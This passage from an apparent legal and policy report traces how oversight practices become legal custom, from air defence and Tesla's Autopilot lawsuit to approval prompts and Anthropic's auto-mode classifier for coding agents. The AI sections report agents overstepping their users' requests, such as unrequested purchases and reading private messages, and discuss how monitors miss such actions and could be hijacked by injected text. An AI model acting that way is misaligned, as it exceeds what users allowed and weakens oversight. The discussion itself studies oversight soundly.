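The reversal did happen, however, and much of it came from the institutions that had promoted the rule. Cranor published her criticism on the FTC's own website less than six years after the Twitter complaint, warning that "What was reasonable in 2006 may not be reasonable in 2016." NIST rewrote the guideline that had made Burr's advice influential. Both agencies' changes of position count against the claim that early guidance binds the law permanently.

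The NIST framework also needed no correction. Its 2014 edition lists managing users' identities and credentials as an outcome, and the 2024 edition lists nearly the same one. NIST reversed its password advice between the two editions, but a company could follow the old or the new advice and still meet that outcome.

This is partly because the framework left the details to other documents. It listed references for each outcome, and those for credentials included NIST's main catalogue of security controls. Until 2020 that catalogue required federal agencies to set a maximum lifetime for passwords. A reader who followed the reference in 2018 would have found the old rule, a year after NIST had abandoned it elsewhere.

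Outcomes are also harder to check. An auditor can easily see whether passwords expire after 90 days, but needs judgment to decide whether a company manages credentials well. Judge Tjoflat objected to the LabMD order for a similar reason, since a court can't easily punish a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody has defined.

The same choice arises with oversight of AI agents, on which NIST has now begun work. Guidance could specify a method, such as having a person approve every edit, or an outcome, such as finding and correcting harmful edits before they affect a customer. The retailer could achieve that outcome with a clerk, a technical block or both. To prove that it had done so, it would have to count the harmful edits that got through.

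## Human supervision of air defence systems and automated cars, 1988 to 2026

A person supervising an AI agent has to notice when it is about to do something wrong, in time to stop it. Soldiers have had the same job in air defence for decades, and drivers have had it since carmakers began selling cars that steer themselves. Supervision was weak at first in both fields, and has since changed a good deal in cars but much less in air defence.

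### Air defence crews

An air defence system uses radar to find hostile aircraft and missiles so that its crew can shoot them down. As missiles became faster, engineers automated more of the work. The crew of an American Patriot battery can set the system to pick a target and wait for a person to authorise the shot, or to fire unless a person stops it. The crew cannot be sure in either mode that the target is a missile.

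Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined some of their best-known failures. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had a few minutes to interpret what the ship's combat system showed, and they mistook the airliner for a fighter diving towards them, although the system's data showed it climbing.

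During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery's system classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after its system indicated a ballistic missile. People were formally in charge of both weapons, but most of what they knew about the targets came from the systems they were supposed to be checking.

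Bode and Watts argue that operators of air defence systems can exercise real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know what else is in the sky, and have time to question what they see. Militaries eroded these conditions gradually, through many separate decisions about design and training, without any government announcing that less control was now acceptable. Bode (2021) writes that decades of practice have "incrementally diminished meaningful human control in specific use of force situations". Bode and Watts think this practice set a precedent for other weapons, because anyone who asks what adequate supervision looks like will find air defence systems already in service. They cite an estimate that 89 states operate them.

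### Does the practice set a norm?

The British government reserves the term "autonomous weapons" for systems that understand "higher-level intent" and can act without human oversight, as Enemark explained to a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. Under that definition, a Patriot battery is not an autonomous weapon and so cannot be a precedent for autonomous weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the government to adopt a definition closer to its allies' and to admit that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use. The British definition seems to help his case, because it leaves the existing form of supervision in place without anyone having to defend it.

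Other objections are harder to answer. A study of failures cannot show how often operators correctly stopped a system from firing, and those occasions rarely make the news. More automation might also have saved the airliner in the *Vincennes* case, because the ship's system had the right altitude and the crew misread it. And in international law, a widespread practice becomes binding custom only if states also follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. Militaries automated air defence because missiles are fast, and there is little sign that they thought the law governed the operator's role.

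Bode and Watts can accept that last point because they use "norm" more loosely, to mean what people come to regard as appropriate. Bode developed the distinction in a 2023 article (cited in a 2025 paper from HCSS, a Dutch research institute) whose title contrasts norms that arise from practice with norms that states deliberate over in public. The looser claim is plausible but difficult to test. Good evidence would be a case in which a diplomat or weapons buyer accepted a minute's supervision for a new weapon because Patriot crews had no more, but the well-known accidents provide no such case.

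Public deliberation has been slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014 and were still negotiating in 2026, although the UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The negotiators' draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, without specifying how much. According to *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a European paper on the dispute, supporters of a new rule think existing humanitarian law does not require enough human control, and opponents think it does. If states eventually agree on the vague wording, somebody will have to decide whether a minute is enough, and the crews' existing routine will be the obvious precedent.

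### Hands on the wheel

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, published a scale called J3016 that grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car controls its own steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

The carmaker therefore needs a way to tell whether the driver is watching. Carmakers first did this by measuring torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already have a torque sensor, which is used to make the motor assist in the direction the driver is turning, so carmakers could check for hands by adding a little software. If the sensor detects no torque for a while, the car shows a message, then sounds a chime, and eventually switches off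 the steering assistance.

Torque on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film, and some Tesla owners hung weights on the wheel to trigger the sensor. A camera facing the driver measures attention more directly. Software estimates the direction of the driver's head or eyes and gives a warning when the driver has looked away from the road for too long, so it can detect someone who is holding the wheel but looking at the floor. The camera costs more, some drivers dislike being filmed, and a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else.

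General Motors put a driver-facing camera in its Super Cruise system in 2017. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it could not rely on steering-wheel torque to check whether they were paying attention.

### How regulators treated the torque sensor

European rules at first required the early method. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment in Europe and many other countries, gained requirements for lane-keeping systems in the late 2010s. A car had to detect whether the driver was holding the wheel, show a warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and add a sound after at most 30. The regulation did not require the car to check where the driver was looking. A carmaker that relied on a camera alone, with no check on the hands, could not have complied.

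In the United States, no federal rule required any particular method. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash and called torque a "poor surrogate means of determining a driver's degree of engagement". In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find a better way to sense attention and restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Tesla did not respond.

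The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does have power over carmakers. Tesla maintains that NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations, but the agency's own investigation later reached similar conclusions. It found that Autopilot had a high degree of control over the car but "weak usage controls", and that drivers in the crashes it studied had not been sufficiently engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States.

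The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly ignored them, eventually for a week. It did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and it could not add a camera to cars built without one. NHTSA soon opened a second investigation, into whether the remedy was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes in updated cars, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers who switched the system off by accident. The count justifies an investigation, but it does not show whether the remedy worked without the number of miles driven before and after the update.

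The UN rules changed in 2024. Regulation 171, written for more capable driver assistance, requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes or head as well as the hands. Regulators kept the old check and added a better one, much as Gibson's theory of rising precautions would predict, and in this case the addition was worthwhile.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The crash that brought torque sensing before a jury happened on 25 April 2019, between the NTSB's recommendations and the recall. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and went at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside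 it. She died and he was badly hurt.

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Tesla explained that the emergency systems were meant to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one.

The car's sensor detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. Tesla argued that a slow warning about missing hands therefore could not have mattered. The plaintiffs replied that this reading showed what was wrong with the sensor. The car had no other measure of attention, so it treated McGee as attentive while he was groping for his phone on the floor.

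The car's log was more damaging. It recorded that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, about once per 100-mile commute. A lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, and he had found that he could clear it by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On average, he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout.

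Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that a one-week suspension from Autopilot would have prevented the crash, because the driver, McGee, would either have been driving without it that day or have been more careful for fear of losing it. But Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers react to suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, and he conceded that McGee might have crashed in an ordinary car. Judge Beth Bloom still let the jury hear him, and pointed out that Tesla had since introduced week-long suspensions itself.

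Moore's proposal for a longer lockout needed no camera. The torque sensor was crude, but it had detected McGee's inattention 23 times, and Tesla had the records. Under the Carroll Towing formula, the burden of a longer lockout would have been some programming and some annoyed customers. A retailer that does nothing about the four-second approvals its software records is open to the same argument.

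### Industry practice and the SAE levels in court

The plaintiffs sued under strict product liability rather than negligence, claiming that the car had a defective design and inadequate warnings. Strict liability depends more on the product than on how carefully the maker behaved. In Florida, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger. Other makers' practices still matter because they affect both what consumers expect and which alternatives were available.

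Tesla argued that its monitoring in 2019 matched that of comparable systems and that no standards body had recommended restricting Level 2 systems to particular roads. The District Court replied that following industry standards is "merely evidence that a product was not defective", as courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*.

As in that case, companies' practices differed, and nobody counted carefully how many followed each one. Tesla said that in 2019 only General Motors could restrict its system to suitable roads. The plaintiffs named Cadillac and General Motors as separate examples, but Cadillac is a General Motors brand. Their expert on autonomous systems, Mary Cummings, also cited Ford's BlueCruise, which did not reach customers until 2021. Tesla probably had the stronger argument about what was customary. It lost the point because custom was not decisive, and because a single rival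 was enough to show that a safer design was feasible.

Tesla did better with the SAE levels. The plaintiffs wanted to keep J3016 out of the trial because Tesla would use it to tell the jury that the driver is responsible for supervising a Level 2 car. They thought it unfair for Tesla to rely on the levels in court when it had never used them in its advertising. Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, because both sides' experts, NHTSA and other carmakers used the scale and she thought it would help the jury.

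The ruling allowed a private committee's definitions to be used in court to describe who was supposed to be watching the road. Courts do not always allow this. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a toolmaker wanted to use a published hammer standard to show that a user's behaviour had been unforeseeable. The court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought it bound the user. Drivers are no more likely to have read J3016 than carpenters are to have read the hammer standard. Anyone who writes "the deployer is responsible for reviewing outputs" into a standard for AI agents should expect developers to quote it to juries in the same way.

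But the levels did not give Tesla a safe harbour. Bloom noted that, under the same SAE document, only Level 5 cars can operate without limits on where and when, which supported the plaintiffs' complaint about the road. The jury could also weigh the committee's definition of the driver's job against what Tesla had told the public. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, predicted that Autopilot would keep checking for hands on the wheel "for at least six months or something like that". In Tesla's survey of 675 drivers in Germany, 47 thought the car could drive itself.

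### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks that share down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

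Besides the driver monitoring, the plaintiffs complained about the unsuitable road, the failure to brake and the warnings. It is unclear from the award how much the monitoring contributed, so the verdict does not establish that torque sensing alone makes a car defective.

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

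Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with three other business associations, relies heavily on custom. It says that ordinary buyers would not have expected camera monitoring, restriction to suitable roads or braking for hazards outside the lane, because these features were not customary in 2019. Florida law also requires juries to judge a product by what was known when the maker built it. The brief adds that the plaintiffs demanded these features only in a car that already had driver assistance, and argues that, by this reasoning, Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no assistance at all.

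The last argument has some force, but it proves less than the Chamber wants. A car that steers itself gives its driver a new reason to look away, so it is reasonable to expect its maker to do more about driver inattention. The General Motors system also weakens the claim that these precautions were beyond the state of the art.

Following industry custom did not protect Tesla from liability, but it may protect the company from punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages, partly because the system complied with industry and regulatory standards. If the Eleventh Circuit reasons the same way, Tesla will save $200 million, or 82 per cent of the award. Compliance with custom would then limit punitive damages but be only evidence on the question of fault. WLF (2026), a business-friendly legal foundation, also argued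 that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify the punitive award.

A smaller reduction is also possible. Florida ordinarily limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which left room for the punitive award. The Chamber would apply it only to Tesla's share, which would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation if it does not throw out the judgment.

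### Why the cars changed faster

For a while, the first design set the standard for cars. UN regulators wrote hands-on detection into law, and Tesla could tell an American court that it was doing what comparable carmakers did. The NTSB made its recommendations in 2017. McGee's crash happened in the second year after that, and it took about six years to get a recall, seven to get a UN rule about where the driver looks, and eight to get a verdict. NIST took roughly as long to abandon forced password changes after the North Carolina study.

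Several things helped to displace the torque sensor. Investigators with no stake in the product published their findings. A competitor was already selling a better method, so critics could point to a working alternative. NHTSA could press Tesla into a recall, and Tesla could update the software remotely. Tesla had started using cabin cameras to monitor drivers in some models by 2021, before either the recall or the trial, so the courts were not solely responsible for the change.

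American law was also unusually open. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), which Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue a carmaker for choosing a restraint without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If NHTSA had written a rule in 2017 that deliberately let carmakers choose between torque sensors and cameras, Tesla might have had a similar defence for using torque sensors, the weaker design.

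Almost none of these pressures apply to air defence. Much of the evidence is secret, and a foreign passenger's family can rarely sue the military that shot down the plane. Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice, but the United States settled in 1996 and paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. No judge ruled on whether the crew had supervised the system adequately. Supervision is also physically harder in air defence. A carmaker can make an inattentive driver look up, but an air defence crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives, however little time that leaves.

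Most AI agents are more like cars than missile batteries in this respect. A refund can usually wait a minute, and a retailer can change its approval software more easily than Tesla could fit cameras to old cars. But critics of the torque sensor could point to fatal crashes that an official board was responsible for investigating, whereas an agent's mistakes are rarely so visible.

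## The oversight designs that early users of AI agents chose, 2023 to 2026

Software developers were the first people to use AI agents in large numbers, so most of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from programming. Coding agents at first asked permission before changing anything. That method became less common during 2026, and Anthropic, a leading vendor, stopped using it by default in August.

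### OpenAI's proposals of December 2023

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when few AI agents existed. The paper, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices. Companies should test whether an agent suits the task, require human approval for important actions, and give the agent cautious default behaviour. They should also show people what the agent is doing and have a second AI system monitor it. It should be possible to trace harm by an agent to somebody, and to switch the agent off at any time.

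In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer, the company that built the product, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on "baseline best practices" so that people could tell who had fallen short. In a footnote, they distinguish these practices from the legal standard of care but add that the practices could provide a foundation for it. A company that would later sell agents was therefore proposing practices that courts could use as a starting point, though it hoped not to anchor the discussion too strongly.

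The paper left the hardest questions open: how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" (it suggested minimum review times as one possibility) and how to measure whether oversight was meaningful. It also warned that a software firm might let coding agents run unsupervised because it thought a competitor was doing so.

### How approval prompts work in practice

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally read relevant files without asking permission, because reading changes nothing. Before editing a file or running a command, it paused and showed the programmer the proposed action. The programmer could allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the program not to ask again about that kind of command. Anthropic found that each request from a programmer, such as to fix a bug, led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

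Many programmers soon reduced the number of approval prompts they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, and such a program can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the prompts.

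Anthropic also let users approve work at an earlier stage. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user can edit or approve it before anything happens. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that they read plans more closely, but it does not measure how many dangers they catch, since a programmer may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach. For the retailer with the refund agent, the equivalent would be a manager approving the agent's rules for closing a recall case, instead of a clerk approving each edit.

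For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked the user for permission by default. OpenAI had not settled on one design, even within ChatGPT. The ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to turn this off. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all.

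### Less oversight, or oversight of another kind?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions to examine how people's habits change with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does between a person's instruction and its next stop.

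Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. A newcomer who checks every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being in a position to intervene, and the rising interruption rate is a sign that people are still watching.

A less favourable reading is that people supervise less as they get used to the agent. Even experienced users leave more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted, and few interruptions are clearly meant to prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users had got enough help to carry on alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reliance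 on automation erodes the skills and awareness people need to step in. Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the experienced users may have been different from the start. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also acknowledges that its default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The study shows that heavy users supervise differently from new ones, but we would need to know how many harmful actions each group stopped to tell whether they supervise better.

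Anthropic nevertheless advised lawmakers not to require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company profits when its agent runs with less friction, so its advice needed better support than usage figures, and six months later it published a test.

### A classifier in place of a person

By then Anthropic had built an alternative to the prompts, called auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Actions that only read files go through at once, and so do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those edits. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which quickly decides whether to allow or block it. If the classifier would block the action, it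 checks again with more careful reasoning. A blocked agent has to find a safer way to continue, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. This design partly addresses a concern that Shavit and colleagues raised in 2023, that text capable of hijacking an agent could also hijack its monitor.

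Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic called auto mode an improvement for people who had been skipping the prompts, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of important systems.

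### The August 2026 test

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would start new sessions in auto mode on its individual and team plans from 14 August. By then, users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone shows little about how carefully they reviewed commands, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A better test is to show people a command they should refuse and see whether they approve it.

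Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

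| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If real work resembled the test, the Carroll Towing formula would make it hard for a deployer that already had the classifier to justify also paying people to approve every action.

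People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 per cent early and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At four seconds per prompt, the retailer's clerk reaches his fiftieth prompt in under four minutes, with 450 still to review.

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. It reports that among business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a programmer would probably look harder at a command that could destroy her own work. Anthropic had also designed the classifier to recognise the kinds of command that the company considers dangerous. A score for blocking dangerous commands is informative only alongside the number of harmless ones blocked, since a classifier that blocked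 everything would score 100 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure from Anthropic's staff helps, but it comes from a different set of actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among those that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work and an AI model graded the harm. The experiment's flaws could easily change the size of the gap it found, but the gap is so wide that those flaws would have to be very large to reverse the ranking for coding commands.

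Anthropic initially kept manual approval as the default for enterprise customers and for firms that reached Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, to give their administrators time to review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the default on every plan in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow on individual and team plans, and promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their default. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

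### Independent studies

People did much better in an experiment unconnected to Anthropic. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones.

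Several differences could explain why this is over four times Anthropic's figure. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people saw only 18 of them, so they had little time to get bored. They spent about eight seconds on each, twice as long as the retailer's clerk. More than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single planted command among many routine ones, and rare problems are easier to miss. Yan's figure may be too low, because most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. That counted as a failure, although many of them were probably glad of the call. Without that action, they blocked about 68 per cent of the overreach.

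A second group in the experiment saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged for review. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three legitimate ones, but people still approved 46 per cent of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach, largely because 114 of their 140 rules told the assistant to "ask", and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomised.

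Programmers' own accounts fall between these results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The 48 per cent figure is probably too high, because respondents could choose several answers and people tend to overstate their own diligence.

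The same survey gives some support to Anthropic's more optimistic reading of its usage data. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52 per cent said they checked the result afterwards. Oversight continued after people stopped reading prompts, though the survey could not measure how well these other checks worked.

People can watch an agent closely and still miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that used a web browser and showed each of its steps. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a clearer display and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully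 more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies are small, but they suggest that a firm may not catch more errors by putting better summaries in its approval prompts.

Some mistakes also can't be seen from the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere. The retailer's clerk had this problem with his one-line prompt.

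### Deployers outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February sample from its programming interface. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Across the sample, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the more complex ones.

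Programmers' habits may not suit these other trades. A programmer can test code before releasing it and restore an old version if it fails. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A retailer can correct a customer's record too, but the correction prevents harm only if someone finds the error before the heater catches fire.

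Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, that it gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its sales and customer support systems. Its platform manager uses auto mode in every session but does not let it approve emails or messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

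Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are not a fair sample of deployers. But Salerno and colleagues found a similar habit among respondents Anthropic had not chosen, 77 per cent of whom looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

### How a vendor's setting becomes thousands of firms' practice

For example, a small firm on a team plan may never have opened Claude Code's settings. On 13 August 2026, its programmers were approving commands themselves. Once the change reached them, a classifier did it instead. A notice appeared on the screen, but nobody at the firm needed to decide anything. At a larger company such as Garner Health, one administrator can set the mode for everybody.

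Vendor defaults matter for the law because courts respect custom as the product of a trade's experience. When tug captains bought radios, each had separately decided that a radio was worth having. If a thousand firms use a classifier because their vendor switched it on, an expert who testifies that "a thousand firms do this" is counting the vendor's decision a thousand times. Approval prompts were also the default before August, so counting the firms that used them then raises the same problem.

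Deployers have some reason to rely on a vendor's judgement. Anthropic could study millions of sessions and hire 1,053 testers, which no ordinary deployer could do, and firms that disliked the new setting could change it back. But a vendor does not know what damage every deployer's agent can do, and it usually does not bear the loss when that damage occurs. A default that suits programmers could therefore spread to firms whose mistakes are much harder to undo.

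Other vendors have been moving the same way. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites documentation for "Auto-review" in OpenAI's Codex and "Auto Mode" in Qwen Code, another coding agent. Michael and Roesner criticise the choice vendors offer between a stream of prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions users can barely see or control. If most vendors adopt such reviewers, a deployer may have trouble buying anything else.

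Because vendors control the defaults centrally, a bad practice is also easier to abandon than forced password changes were. Anthropic replaced the approval prompt for many users within weeks of announcing its test results. But documents written when prompts were normal will not change along with the defaults. Insurers may keep asking on their forms whether a person approves the agent's actions, and the committee working on the draft European standard has to describe oversight while vendors are changing it.

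### Is there a custom yet?

Under *Trimarco v. Klein*, a custom has to be well defined to count, and it would be hard to show that having a person approve every action was a custom, even in programming. Such approval was the default until August 2026, but a large minority of sessions already ran without it. Automatic review is too new to be a custom, and through most of 2026 whether a firm could use it depended on the plan it had bought.

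A looser description fits the evidence better. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that programmers typically hand over a limited task and stay nearby, "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved". They rely increasingly on evidence such as passing tests. This approach, together with the extra care that people report taking over deletions, live systems and messages to others, is the closest programmers have to a shared practice. It is vague enough that almost any firm could claim to comply, as the mining company in *Mayhew* tried to do by asking about railings in general.

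Even where firms use approval prompts, a court would have to decide which part of the practice is the custom. Employers provide the prompts, and employees approve 97 per cent of what they are shown, often without reading much of it. A defendant will describe the custom as human approval, but a claimant can describe it as clicking through prompts. There was a similar ambiguity over radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

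There is even less published evidence on refund agents, so the retailer's expert would probably have to rely on evidence from programming. That could hurt the retailer, because its clerk uses a method that a major coding vendor has largely given up, and he uses it on records that affect people's safety, where programmers say they take more care. Since August 2026, the claimant's lawyer has also been able to ask what share of dangerous edits the clerk catches and compare the answer with 13.6 per cent.

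## Europe's human oversight rules and the standard that fills them in, 2016 to 2026

European legislators required human oversight of some AI systems before most firms had used an AI agent, so judges there don't have to start from industry custom. But they described oversight only in general terms, so regulators, courts and a standards committee have had to decide what it involves.

### Article 22 and token reviewers

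The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The usual example is a computer refusing someone a loan.

The word "solely" in Article 22 left a loophole, since a company could pay someone to press a button at the end of the process and say that a person had decided. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they finalised in February 2018, writing that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

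Courts have also been sceptical of token reviewers. Uber shut out several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and it told the Dutch courts that its staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

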